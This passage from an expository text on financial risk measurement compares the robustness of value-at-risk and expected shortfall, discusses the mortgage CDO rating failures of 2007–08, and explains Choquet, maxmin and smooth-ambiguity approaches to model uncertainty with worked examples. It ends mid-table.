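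Historical VaR passes this test wherever only one number qualifies as the 97.5% quantile. Historical ES fails it at every distribution if C contains all distributions with a finite mean. To see why, move 0.1% of probability in position A from no loss to a loss of 10,000. The Lévy distance is at most 0.001, and VaR is still 0 because there is no loss in 97.9% of cases. But ES rises from 80 to

(0.001 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.025 = 480

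With a loss of 1 million instead of 10,000, it would be 40,080. Every coherent measure that is a weighted average of quantiles fails in the same way, because coherence requires that the weights never decrease as the losses grow. An average of the quantiles between 97.5% and, say, 99.999% would be robust and, on a small sample, almost the same as ES, but it is not coherent.

To quantify the problem, Cont and colleagues calculate a sensitivity function, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as one mixes in a small probability of a loss z. For historical VaR, it is the same for every z above the VaR. For historical ES at 97.5%, and z above the VaR, it is

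S(z) = 40 × (z − VaR) + VaR − ES

This grows without limit as z grows. They illustrate the difference with 1,000 loss scenarios for a Société Générale derivatives portfolio with a 99% VaR of $8.887 million and a 99% ES of $9.291 million. The 99% ES is the average of the ten largest losses, so one additional scenario with a loss of $20 million raises it by about 12%. The effect on VaR is small and does not depend on the size of the additional loss.

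VaR owes this advantage to the historical method. Many banks instead fit a family of distributions to the data, such as the normal or the Laplace, which has fatter tails. The sensitivity to a large loss then depends on the family:

| Estimation method | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | bounded | linear in the loss |
| Laplace distribution | linear | linear |
| Normal distribution | quadratic | quadratic |

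A normal fit is the most sensitive because it estimates the standard deviation from squared losses and multiplies it by a constant to get either measure.

Cont and colleagues conclude that no measure in this class is both coherent and robust, and they see this as a possible reason to abandon measures that depend only on the distribution of losses. They add that measuring a firm's exposure to a crisis of the whole financial system requires knowing how its losses move with outside factors, information that the distribution of its own losses does not contain.

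Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that the Lévy distance is unsuitable for measuring risk. Any distribution, however heavy its tail, is arbitrarily close in this distance to distributions with no tail, so a measure that is robust in this sense must largely ignore the tail. By the same standard, even the average loss is not robust. Krätschmer and his coauthors consider it odd to favour a measure for ignoring the tail, since underestimated tails were a major problem in the financial crisis.

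They add a second term to the distance, the difference between the two distributions' averages of |x|ᵖ. The larger p is, the more closely the tails must agree for two distributions to count as close. Their index of robustness is 1/p for the lowest p at which a measure is robust. The index is at most 1 for any law-invariant convex measure, a class that includes all the coherent ones, and it is exactly 1 for ES. It is only 1/2 for a measure that adds a multiple of the downside standard deviation to the mean loss. Replacing VaR with ES therefore reduces robustness somewhat, but no coherent measure has a higher index than ES.

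With p = 1, the two versions of position A are no longer close, because their mean losses differ by 10. ES changed by 400, which is 40 times as much. In general, ES at 97.5% never changes by more than 40 times the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one must move the losses to turn one distribution into the other. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013), people in risk management usually mean continuity in this distance by robustness. The mean and ES are continuous in this distance everywhere, and VaR is continuous wherever its quantile is unique.

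That condition on VaR fails when the probability of B's event is exactly 2.5%. There is then no loss in exactly 97.5% of cases, so every number from 0 to 100 is a 97.5% quantile. The candidate models put this probability between 1% and 5%, so VaR jumps within that range, while ES rises gradually. Both definitions of robustness concern the effect of an error of a given size. A and B have the same distribution under P, so they count as equally robust, although the error for B is likely to be much larger.

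### Unknown dependence between losses

Banks usually estimate the distribution of each loss separately and then choose a model of how the losses depend on each other, for which data are harder to find. Suppose that the probability of 2% is correct for both A and B, but that the bank doesn't know how often their events happen together:

| Probability of both events together | VaR of A + B | ES of A + B |
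|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.04% (independent events) | 100 | 101.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 140 |
| 2% (always together) | 0 | 160 |

VaR is lowest in the last row, where the bank can lose 200 at once, because the chance of any loss has fallen to 2%. ES rises with the overlap, up to 160, the sum of the ES of the two positions taken separately.

Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, call a measure aggregation-robust if small changes in the distribution of the summed losses change the measure only slightly when the distributions of the separate losses are fixed. ES is aggregation-robust and VaR isn't, which reverses the ranking of Cont and colleagues. The ranking reverses because fixing the separate distributions rules out moving a little probability to an enormous loss, the change that made ES fail before.

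Their example against VaR has two losses, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one joint model, the losses are either both below 1/2 and add up to 1/2, or both above 1/2 and add up to 3/2. The VaR of the sum at the 50% level is then 1/2. Mixing in any chance, however small, that the losses are independent raises it to 1.

Embrechts and colleagues also calculate how much VaR and ES can vary in realistic cases. For a portfolio of 20 losses with different distributions, some heavy-tailed, VaR at 97.5% can range from 21.4 to 100.7, depending on the dependence between the losses, and ES from 29.2 to 102.4. As the number of losses grows, the highest possible VaR approaches the highest possible ES, while the lowest possible VaR generally stays below the lowest possible ES. VaR therefore has the wider range, but they stress that both ranges are wide. *Upper Comonotonicity and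 Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) also finds that the tail risk of a sum is highly sensitive to imperfect knowledge of the dependence.

### Mortgage securities in 2007–08

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into pools and sold asset-backed securities (ABSs), which are claims on the borrowers' payments. Each pool had layers, called tranches, and losses fell on the lower tranches first. Banks then bundled tranches of many ABSs into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had their own tranches.

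In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) drew mostly on 87 interviews to trace how rating agencies evaluated these products. He explains that a rating from Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch reflects a security's probability of default, and a rating from Moody's reflects its expected loss. Both depend only on the modelled distribution, so ratings worked much like a law-invariant measure. A corporate bond and a CDO tranche with the same modelled probability of default got the same grade. Investors then compared securities of the same grade by the interest those securities paid, and regulators let banks hold much less capital against the high grades.

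The modelled probabilities were far too low. The table shows the chance of default within three years that S&P's software assumed in June 2006, and the share of American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009:

| Rating | Assumed | Realised |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
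| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The other error was in the assumed dependence between securities. For two ABSs of the same type, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3, and Moody's used a similar value. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency modelled the mortgages underlying the securities and found a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB tranches. They were not responsible for rating these CDOs and never wrote up the result.

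Vasicek's model, the simplest of the formulas in use, shows how much the difference matters. In this model a security defaults when a weighted sum of a common factor and a factor of its own falls below a threshold, and the correlation c determines the weight of the common factor. If each security defaults with probability p, the probability that more than a share s of a large pool defaults is

Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(s)] / √c )

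where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As an illustration, take p = 5% and a tranche that loses 100 if more than 30% of the pool defaults:

| Correlation | Probability of loss | VaR at 97.5% | ES at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 0 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 100 | 100 |

The agencies had no obvious reason to think 0.3 too low. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, S&P carried it over from its practice for companies in the same industry. An econometric estimate from losses on American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 gave only 0.06, but house prices did not fall nationwide in those years. The pools already contained mortgages from many regions, so a nationwide fall was the main risk left in an ABS, and combining many ABSs could hardly reduce it. MacKenzie argues that the agencies in effect counted the benefit of diversification twice,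 once for the ABS and again for the CDO.

The selection effect was also present. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB tranches unprofitable. With 0.3 they were very profitable, and CDOs were soon buying about 90% of newly issued BBB subprime tranches. Demand was therefore strongest for the securities whose combined risk the models understated most.

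In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on CDOs made from ABSs at $290 billion, the largest item in its total of $1.4 trillion. At least half of this fell on banks. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on such CDOs, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and UBS $21.9 billion, while the insurer AIG wrote down $33.2 billion on protection it had sold against their default. Much of this came from the safest tranches, which paid so little interest that the banks had trouble selling them and kept them. The write-downs measure the capital shortfall only roughly, since they also reflect market prices that fell in anticipation of further defaults. But Citigroup and AIG came close to failure, so their capital was too small for the risk.

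### Is the model at fault, or the property?

Defenders of law invariance can reply that all of these failures come from a wrong P. If the agencies had used a correlation of 0.8 and realistic default rates, most of the CDO tranches would not have received high ratings, and law-invariant capital rules would have worked as intended. Giving up law invariance also does not protect against bad inputs, because the supervisor who charges each position its expected loss given a rise in interest rates needs probabilities too, and can get them wrong.

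Krätschmer and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this reply. The historical estimate of a law-invariant convex measure converges to the true figure as data accumulate, provided that the process generating the losses does not change over time and its long-run averages settle down. Under those conditions, a bank with enough data will have the right capital. The mortgage data of 1995–2002 came from a period of rising house prices, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

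The reply is correct about the size of the errors in 2007–08, but it doesn't answer the complaint about A and B. Suppose the bank revises its model and gives B's event a probability of 3%. The ES of B rises to 100, and the ES of A stays at 80. Now consider a position that loses 100 only if B's event and an independent event with probability two-thirds both happen. Under the revised model the probability of this loss is 2%, so the position has the same law as A and gets the same capital of 80. The candidate models put the probability of this loss between 0.67% and 3.3%, and its ES between 27 and 100. Revising P, or averaging the candidates into a single model, changes which positions are paired, but some well-understood position still gets the same capital as a poorly understood one.

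A deliberately cautious P, one that gives the doubtful events high probabilities, can fail because the probabilities have to add up. Suppose there are two kinds of borrower that never default in the same period. Long records show that one or the other defaults in 4% of periods, but not how the 4% divides between them. Each kind's default probability could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The supervisor would like 100 of capital held against a loss of 100 from either kind, which requires a probability of at least 2.5% for each. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single model can do this, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 5%, and the records fix their sum at 4%.

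MacKenzie also reports an objection that would apply even if P were correct. The economists Coval, Jurek and Stafford argue that senior CDO tranches default mainly in severe recessions, when investors can least afford losses, while a corporate bond with the same probability of default often defaults for reasons specific to the company. The two should therefore not have the same price just because their losses have the same law. For a bank's capital, a defender of law invariance can answer that the risk measure is applied to the bank's total loss. If the tranche tends to lose money when the rest of the portfolio does, the distribution of the total is worse with the tranche than with the bond, and ES is higher. That answer works only if the bank has a good model of the dependence between the tranche and the rest of the portfolio, which is usually the part of P it knows least about.

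A bank could also keep the law-invariant figure and report the doubt about the model separately. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) proposes several measures of model risk around a given reference distribution, which the bank could report beside its VaR or ES. The highest ES among the candidate models is 100 for B, compared with 80 under P, while for A both figures are 80. Supervisors could turn the difference into an additional charge, as they already do with some stress adjustments. The bank would then hold 100 against B and 80 against A, and its total capital would no longer be law-invariant under P.

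## Replacing one probability with many: Choquet and maxmin expected utility

Supervisors who add a charge for model risk, such as the extra 20 for position B, need a rule for setting it. Two theories of choice from the 1980s provide such rules. In Choquet expected utility, a person attaches one number to each event, but the numbers for disjoint events need not add up to the number for their union. In maxmin expected utility, she uses a set of ordinary probabilities and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility.

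### Mixtures and hedging

David Schmeidler, who developed Choquet expected utility and co-developed maxmin expected utility, started from an example with two coins. Many tests have shown that one coin is fair, and nobody knows anything about the other. A person with a single probability measure will probably give heads 50% for both coins, and then she has to treat bets on them alike. But for the second coin, the 50% only reflects having no reason to favour one side. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, report that Schmeidler found this counterintuitive and was not trying to explain Ellsberg's results.

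He used a framework by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an act gives the person a lottery with known probabilities in every state, so acts can be mixed. In each state, an equal mixture of f and g gives her a 50% chance of f's lottery and a 50% chance of g's. The independence axiom says that if she prefers f to g, she still prefers f after mixing both with the same third act in the same proportions. Together with a few standard axioms, it implies that she maximizes expected utility under a single probability measure.

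Suppose that f pays $100 if the unknown coin lands heads, g pays $100 if it lands tails, and she is indifferent between them. If she mixes each equally with g, independence implies that she is also indifferent between g alone and an equal mixture of f and g. But the mixture gives her a 50% chance of $100 whichever way the coin lands, so her doubts about the coin no longer matter. The axiom does not account for the fact that mixing with g hedges f but not g itself.

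The hedge depends on the coin landing before the lottery is drawn, as it does in this framework. If the lottery came first, she would end up with one of the two bets and the same doubts as before. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, reverse the order and obtain a version of Choquet expected utility that is dual to Schmeidler's.

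In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler (1989) required independence only for comonotonic acts. Two acts f and g are comonotonic if f is never better in one state s than in another state t while g is better in t than in s. The bets on heads and tails are not comonotonic, but two bets of different sizes on heads are. Comonotonic acts cannot hedge each other, so the coin example is no objection to the weaker axiom, although Machina later constructed plausible choices that violate it too.

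Comonotonic independence and the other standard axioms together imply that the person has a utility function and a unique capacity ν. A capacity assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and it never assigns an event a smaller number than any part of that event. For the unknown coin, she may have ν(heads) = ν(tails) = 0.4. She ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utility with respect to ν.

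### Computing a Choquet integral

Schmeidler's capacity measures how willing she is to bet on an event. For losses, we need a different weight. Losing 100 on heads is the same as losing 100 for certain and winning 100 on tails. If utility is linear and she values the bet on tails at 40, the loss therefore counts as 100 − 40 = 60. In general, the weight of a loss event E is

w(E) = 1 − ν(not E)

This is again a capacity. For the coin, the two loss weights are 0.6 each and add up to more than 1.

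The two kinds of borrower in the last section show how the integral works. Take as weights the highest default probabilities that the records allow, so w is 3% for each kind and 4% for "either". A loan book loses 100 if the first kind defaults, 40 if the second kind defaults, and nothing otherwise. We compute its Choquet integral as follows:

1. Arrange the possible losses in order: 0, 40, 100.
2. Take the first 40 of loss. The book loses at least this much if either kind defaults, so it counts 40 × 0.04 = 1.6.
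3. Take the next 60. The book loses this part only if the first kind defaults, so it counts 60 × 0.03 = 1.8.
4. Add the layers: 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4.

For any position X without gains, the formula is

∫ w(X > t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

If w is an ordinary probability, the result is the expected loss. With a probability of 2% for each kind of borrower, the steps give 40 × 0.04 + 60 × 0.02 = 2.8, which equals 100 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.02.

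We can also write 3.4 as 100 × 0.03 + 40 × 0.01. The first kind of borrower gets its full weight of 3%, and the second gets only the 1% that it adds to the first. In a mirrored book, which loses 40 on the first kind and 100 on the second, the weights are swapped and the total is again 3.4. The weight of an event thus depends on where its loss ranks. Two positions that rank the states in the same way use the same weights, so the Choquet integral of their sum is the sum of their Choquet integrals. The book and its mirror image rank the states differently. Together they lose 140 whenever either kind defaults, so it no longer matters how the 4% is split between the two kinds. Their combined integral is 140 × 0.04 = 5.6, which is less than the 6.8 we get by adding their separate integrals.

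### The worst case over a prior set

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence further in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). Their certainty independence axiom applies only to mixtures with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state. Mixing two acts with the same constant act changes their scale and level equally, so it cannot hedge either one. They also added an uncertainty aversion axiom, under which a person who is indifferent between f and g likes any mixture of them at least as much as f.

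Together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity, these axioms hold exactly when she ranks acts by

min over Q in C of E_Q[u(f)]

where C is a closed and convex set of probability measures. If she is not indifferent between all acts, there is only one such set.

A drawing with two states shows why. Each act is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the two states. By uncertainty aversion, the acts at least as good as f form a convex region, so some straight line through f has the whole region on one side. The slope of this line determines a probability measure on the two states. Under this measure, the expected utility of f equals the value she gives it, and no other act has an expected utility below its value. Certainty independence ensures that the same measure works at every scale and level of utility. If we collect these measures for all acts, the value of each act is its lowest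 expected utility over the collection.

When utility is linear and outcomes are expressed as losses, the axioms of maxmin expected utility become those of a coherent risk measure. Certainty independence corresponds to cash invariance and positive homogeneity. Together with these properties, uncertainty aversion gives subadditivity. A coherent risk measure is therefore a maxmin rule that uses the highest expected loss instead of the lowest expected utility.

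Both theories can explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, compute the values of four $100 bets, assuming that utility equals money. For Choquet expected utility they use the capacity in the second column, and for maxmin they allow every split of the 60 balls:

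| Colours that win $100 | Capacity | Choquet value | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 1/6 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

In both columns of values, red beats black, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow".

### Convex capacities and their core

A capacity is convex if, for all events E and F,

ν(E) + ν(F) ≤ ν(E or F) + ν(E and F)

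The core of ν is the set of probability measures that give every event E at least probability ν(E). In terms of losses, these measures give E at most probability w(E). Schmeidler proved that if ν is convex, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the core, and that Choquet preferences satisfy uncertainty aversion exactly when ν is convex.

The capacity in the table is convex. Every measure in its core assigns probability 1/3 to red and between 1/6 and 1/2 to black (15 to 45 black balls). The lowest probability is 1/6 for black and 1/2 for "red or yellow", so the worst case over this range gives the same values as the Choquet column. For the loan book, the worst model assigns 3% to the first kind of borrower and 1% to the second, which gives the expected loss of 3.4 we computed.

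Neither theory contains the other. Someone with ν(heads) = ν(tails) = 0.6 enjoys betting on the unknown coin, and maxmin cannot represent her preferences. Conversely, some prior sets are not the core of any capacity. Gilboa and Marinacci give an example with three states, which we can take to be no default, a partial loss and a total loss on a loan. The bank knows only that a partial loss is at least twice as likely as a total loss. A position that loses 2 on a total loss and gains 1 on a partial loss therefore has an expected loss of at most zero under every model consistent with this. A capacity records only the highest probability of each event, which is 1/3 for a total loss and 1 for a partial loss, and drops the constraint on their ratio. Its core then contains a model with a 1/3 chance of a total loss and no chance of a partial one, so the Choquet integral of the position is 2/3.

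Gilboa and Marinacci also compare Choquet and maxmin expected utility in practice. An economist can get a prior set from almost any model by letting some of its parameters vary over a range. Specifying a capacity requires a number for every event and is often intractable. But the richness of prior sets can be a hindrance in applications such as medical decisions.

### Worst cases for A and B

Across the candidate models, the worst-case expected loss is 2 for A and 5 for B. The corresponding capacity w is 2% for A's event and 5% for B's. A bet on B's event has a weight of only ν = 1%, and the gap of four percentage points between w and ν reflects how uncertain the bank is about that event's probability. For A's event, both weights are 2%.

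An expected loss is far too small to serve as capital, so Shen and colleagues consider the worst-case ES, which is the highest ES under any candidate model. As in the last section, it is 80 for A and 100 for B.

### A worst case can be law-invariant

Using a capacity or taking a worst case does not rule out law invariance. Ordinary ES, for example, is law invariant and can be written either as a Choquet integral with respect to a capacity or as a worst-case expectation over a set of probabilities.

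Let g be a function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that never decreases, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Then w(E) = g(P(E)) is a capacity, and its Choquet integral is called a distortion risk measure:

ρ(X) = ∫ g(P(X > t)) dt, for a position X without gains

This depends only on the probabilities P(X > t), so it is law-invariant. For the mean, g(p) = p. For VaR at 97.5%, g(p) jumps from 0 to 1 once p exceeds 2.5%. For ES, g(p) is 40p up to p = 2.5% and 1 above that, so the ES of A is 100 × g(0.02) = 80. We can split the loan book's loss into layers as before. If each kind of borrower defaults with probability 2%, the first 40 counts in full, the next 60 counts at 80%, and ES is 40 + 48 = 88.

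Grant and Kajii (2005) show in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors* that a distorted probability corresponds to a convex capacity if and only if the distortion function g is concave, as it is for ES but not for VaR. A person with a concave g is therefore both probabilistically sophisticated and a maxmin decision maker whose prior set is the core.

For ES, the core consists of all models Q whose density against P is at most 40. The density dQ/dP says how many times as likely Q makes each state as P does. So

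ES(X) = max { E_Q[X] : dQ/dP ≤ 40 }

The worst model for any position puts as much probability on the largest losses as the set allows. For A, it multiplies the probability of the loss event by 40, from 2% to 80%, and spreads the remaining 20% over the other states, so the expected loss is 80. For B, another model in the set does the same with B's loss event.

Nobody believes that either event has a probability of 80%, and no candidate model for B goes above 5%. The set depends only on P and the number 40, so it would be the same if the bank knew P perfectly. It expresses an aversion to large losses as a set of priors and doesn't indicate which probabilities are doubtful. In the worst-case ES of Shen and colleagues, the bank adds that information by allowing densities of up to 40 against any of the candidate models. The probability of A's event can still reach at most 80%, while that of B's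 can reach 100%.

Grant and Kajii's own example is a family of rules with two parameters. A special case gives a weight of 90% to the expected utility under P and 10% to the worst possible outcome. This is a maxmin rule, since the prior set consists of all mixtures of 90% of P with 10% of any other model that treats P's impossible events as impossible. It also explains the Allais choices. Let $5 million have utility 1, $1 million utility 0.9 and nothing utility 0:

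| Act | Expected utility | Worst outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1: $1 million for certain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a2: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.901 | 0 | 0.811 |
| a3: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| a4: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.099 | 0 | 0.089 |

This person prefers a1 to a2 and a3 to a4. The models in her prior set differ in the probability they assign to every event that is neither certain nor impossible, so Marinacci's theorem on when maxmin and probabilistic sophistication conflict does not apply.

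### When a prior set is law-invariant

A coherent measure is law-invariant if it assigns the same value to any two random variables with the same law under P. Its prior set is law-invariant if, whenever it contains a model Q, it also contains every model whose density has the same law under P as the density of Q. If the prior set is closed and convex and P is atomless, the measure is law-invariant exactly when its prior set is.

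Suppose first that the set is law-invariant and that X and Y have the same law. Let Q be the worst model for X, with density D, so that ρ(X) = E[D × X] under P. We construct a density D′ that, for each amount x, has the same distribution over the states in which Y loses x as D has over the states in which X loses x. These two groups of states have the same total probability, and such a D′ always exists because P is atomless. D′ has the same law as D, so its model is in the set, and E[D′ × Y] = E[D × X]. Hence ρ(Y) is at least ρ(X). Exchanging X and Y gives the reverse inequality, so ρ(X) = ρ(Y).

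Now suppose that the measure is law-invariant, that Q is in the set with density D, and that D′ has the same law as D. For any position X, the same construction produces a position X′ that varies with D exactly as X varies with D′. Then E[D′ × X] = E[D × X′], which is at most ρ(X′), and ρ(X′) = ρ(X) because X and X′ have the same law. The model with density D′ therefore never gives an expected loss above ρ. Since the set contains all such models, it contains this one. (If densities and losses can take infinitely many values, both halves need an additional limit argument.)

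The candidate set for A and B fails the test because it contains a model that makes B's event 2.5 times as likely as under P, but none that does this to A's event. If a bank instead takes the worst case over all models within some distance of P, its set will usually be law-invariant, because the usual measures of distance, such as relative entropy, depend only on the law of the density. Such a bank is equally cautious about A and B.

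### Where does the prior set come from?

The maxmin theorem shows only that a person who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she had a particular set of priors. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that information and taste jointly determine this set. Someone who bets on a coin as if heads had a probability of exactly 50% may know that the coin is fair, or she may know nothing about it and not mind the ambiguity.

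Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn to show that choices between bets cannot identify which compositions a person considers possible. One maxmin decision maker considers only compositions in which black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Another person considers every split of the 60 black and yellow balls but gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4. She values the bet on black at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 of the prize, the same as the first person, and the two agree on every other bet too.

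Siniscalchi's remedy is to look for a group of acts among which the person behaves like an expected utility maximiser with one particular probability measure and no other. He calls such a measure a plausible prior. Among acts that pay at least as much on yellow as on black, both people use the measure that gives yellow 1/6 and black 1/2. Among the remaining acts, they use the measure with these two probabilities exchanged. The choices therefore determine these two measures, whichever description we use, but we can't tell from them whether the person also considers other compositions possible.

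A bank, by contrast, chooses its set and can give reasons for it. Shen and colleagues suggest taking every model that gives a well-understood position the same law as P and lies within some distance ε of P. For A and B, this fixes the probability of A's event and lets B's vary. The bank must still use judgment to choose ε, or to choose a range from the data. B's event happened twice in 100 periods. If the bank excludes only the probabilities that give two or fewer events less than a 5% chance, its range for B's event goes up to about 6.2%. The worst-case expected loss of B is then 6.2 rather than 5, although its worst-case ES stays at 100. This arbitrariness is a weakness of the approach, but a bank that uses P alone has also chosen a set, with one model in it, and that choice is much harder to defend for B.

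### Is the minimum too cautious?

Gilboa and Marinacci address the complaint that judging choices by their worst case is "almost paranoid", as if nature picked the probabilities to spite the decision maker. They reply that the axioms are not extreme and that the prior set need not contain every model the decision maker considers possible. She may know that the true model lies in a large set D and still behave as if only a smaller set C mattered. They cite a model by Gajdos and colleagues that derives such a smaller set from axioms. This reply works for a set inferred from choices, but not for one meant to contain every model that fits the evidence, which is how the statistician Abraham Wald understood his earlier minimax rule.

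One alternative is alpha-maxmin, which gives weight α to the worst model and 1 − α to the best. For losses,

ρ(X) = α × (highest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss)

With α = 3/4, the milder rule assigns B a figure of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. It assigns position B′, which loses 100 unless B's event happens, a figure of 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 95 = 98. In this example, pure worst-case reasoning with a narrower range, from 2% to 4%, gives the same figures. With α = 1/2, the figures are 3 and 97, the same as under a single model that gives B's event a probability of 3%.

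Siniscalchi's difficulty also makes α hard to interpret. Gilboa and Marinacci describe an attempt by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci to separate the set of probabilities from the attitude toward uncertainty. This approach drops uncertainty aversion from the maxmin axioms and defines the set through preferences between two acts that still hold when both are mixed with any third act. The weight α can then differ from one act to another. Later work showed that if α must be the same for all acts and there are finitely many states, it can only be 0 or 1.

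Alpha-maxmin can also violate subadditivity. Suppose a bank knows nothing about the probabilities of three states, and α, the weight on the worst case, is 3/4. X loses 100 in the first two states and Y loses 100 in the last two, so each has a risk of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75. Together they lose 200 in the middle state and 100 in the others, so their combined risk is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175, which exceeds the sum of the separate risks, 150. Under a worst-case measure, the combined risk never exceeds that sum.

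Neither rule depends on how plausible each model in the set is. As long as the bank keeps 5% in the set as a probability for B's event, that figure counts the same whether the records make it nearly as credible as 2% or barely credible.

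## Weighing several models: smooth ambiguity

A bank can weight each candidate model by how credible it is, instead of either keeping it or leaving it out. Suppose the bank has two models. One has weight 3/4 and gives B's event a probability of 1%, and the other has weight 1/4 and gives it 5%. Both give A's event a probability of 2%.

### Averaging the models

A Bayesian treats the weights as probabilities that each model is right, and averages the models into one:

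ν(E) = Σ μ(π) × π(E), summed over the models π

μ(π) is the weight of model π. Statisticians call ν the predictive distribution. ν assigns B's event a probability of 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, although neither model assigns it 2%.

An average of probability measures is itself a probability measure, because each model is additive over disjoint events and so the average is too. Someone who ranks positions by their laws under ν is therefore probabilistically sophisticated, and a bank that calculates its ES from ν has a law-invariant risk measure with ν as its reference model. Since ν assigns both events a probability of 2%, the ES is 80 for both A and B.

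The weights can reflect the data. B's record of two events in 100 independent periods has a probability of 18.5% under the 1% model and 8.1% under the 5% model. By Bayes' rule, a bank that started with equal weights would now give the models weights of about 0.69 and 0.31, respectively.

The bank must average the models before it applies ES. The ES of B is 40 under the first model and 100 under the second, and a bank that used the weighted average of 55 would hold less capital for B than for A. The order doesn't matter for expected losses, since the weighted average of 1 and 5 is 2, which is also the expected loss under ν.

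Averaging uses the evidence about each model's credibility, but the result doesn't show how far apart the models were. Averaging treats the 2% for B's event the same as the 2% for A's, so it cannot explain why someone would prefer Ellsberg's known urn whichever colour they bet on.

### The smooth ambiguity formula

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but do not average the models straight away. A person with their preferences ranks acts by

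V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

She calculates the expected utility of the act under each model π, transforms each result by an increasing function φ, and then averages the transformed values with the weights μ. If φ is linear, averaging before transforming gives the same result, so she maximises expected utility under ν. If φ is concave, she dislikes a spread in the expected utilities, just as a person with a concave u dislikes a spread in wealth.

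With losses and a linear u, the curve must bend the other way, so φ is convex. Undoing φ at the end turns the result back into an amount of loss:

ρ(X) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(π) × φ(E_π[X]) )

With φ(x) = x², the values are

ρ(A) = √(2²) = 2

ρ(B) = √(0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 5²) = √7 ≈ 2.65

With a linear φ, both are 2. For the opposite positions A′ and B′, which lose 100 unless the event happens, φ(x) = x² gives 98 for A′ and about 98.02 for B′. The person therefore dislikes B more than A and B′ more than A′, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

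Unlike a worst-case value, this one falls gradually as a bad model loses credibility. If B's event happens only once in the next 100 periods, the weight of the 5% model drops from 25% to about 3%, and the value of B drops from 2.65 to 1.29.

### Beliefs and attitudes

Two axioms say that the person maximises expected utility, both when she chooses between lotteries with known odds and when she bets on which model is right. Her choices between lotteries reveal u, and her bets reveal the weights μ and a second utility function v. Under each model an act is a lottery, and she finds some sure amount as good as that lottery. A third axiom requires her to value the act as she would a bet that pays the sure amount for whichever model is right. With linear u, B is then equivalent to a bet that costs 1 if the 1% model is right and 5 if the 5% model is.

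The function φ is v expressed on the utility scale of u. It is concave if the decision maker is more averse to risk about the model than to risk in a lottery. In the working paper that preceded the article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) give the example of a manager who consults several experts about a venture. The manager may think that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but be much less sure of this figure than of a known 20% chance in a lottery, and treat it with more caution.

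The smooth model's main attraction is that it separates ambiguity, represented by μ, from the attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ. A maxmin prior set mixes the two, which makes it hard to study how a contract changes when the employee is more ambiguity-averse than the employer but has the same information. In the smooth model, an economist can give both the same μ and vary only φ. Similarly, a bank and its supervisor can agree on the weights 3/4 and 1/4 and still value B at 2 and 2.65.

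Klibanoff and colleagues mention that a rank-dependent rule could replace the inner expected utility. ES is such a rule, but with φ(x) = x² applied to the ES figures of 40 and 100, the value of B is about 61, still less than the 80 for A. This is because ES cannot rise above 100, so the 5% model adds too little to outweigh the 1% model. Raising the figures to a power above about 6, instead of 2, would give B a higher value than A.

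### From averaging to the worst case

Squaring has the drawback that the charge for ambiguity depends on the level of losses. If the bank adds a sure loss of 10 to B, the value rises by about 9.5 instead of 10, which violates cash invariance. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion requires an exponential φ. For losses this gives

ρ(X) = (1/α) × ln( Σ μ(π) × exp(α × E_π[X]) )

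where α > 0 measures the aversion. The value of B rises with α:

| α | Value of B |
|---|---|
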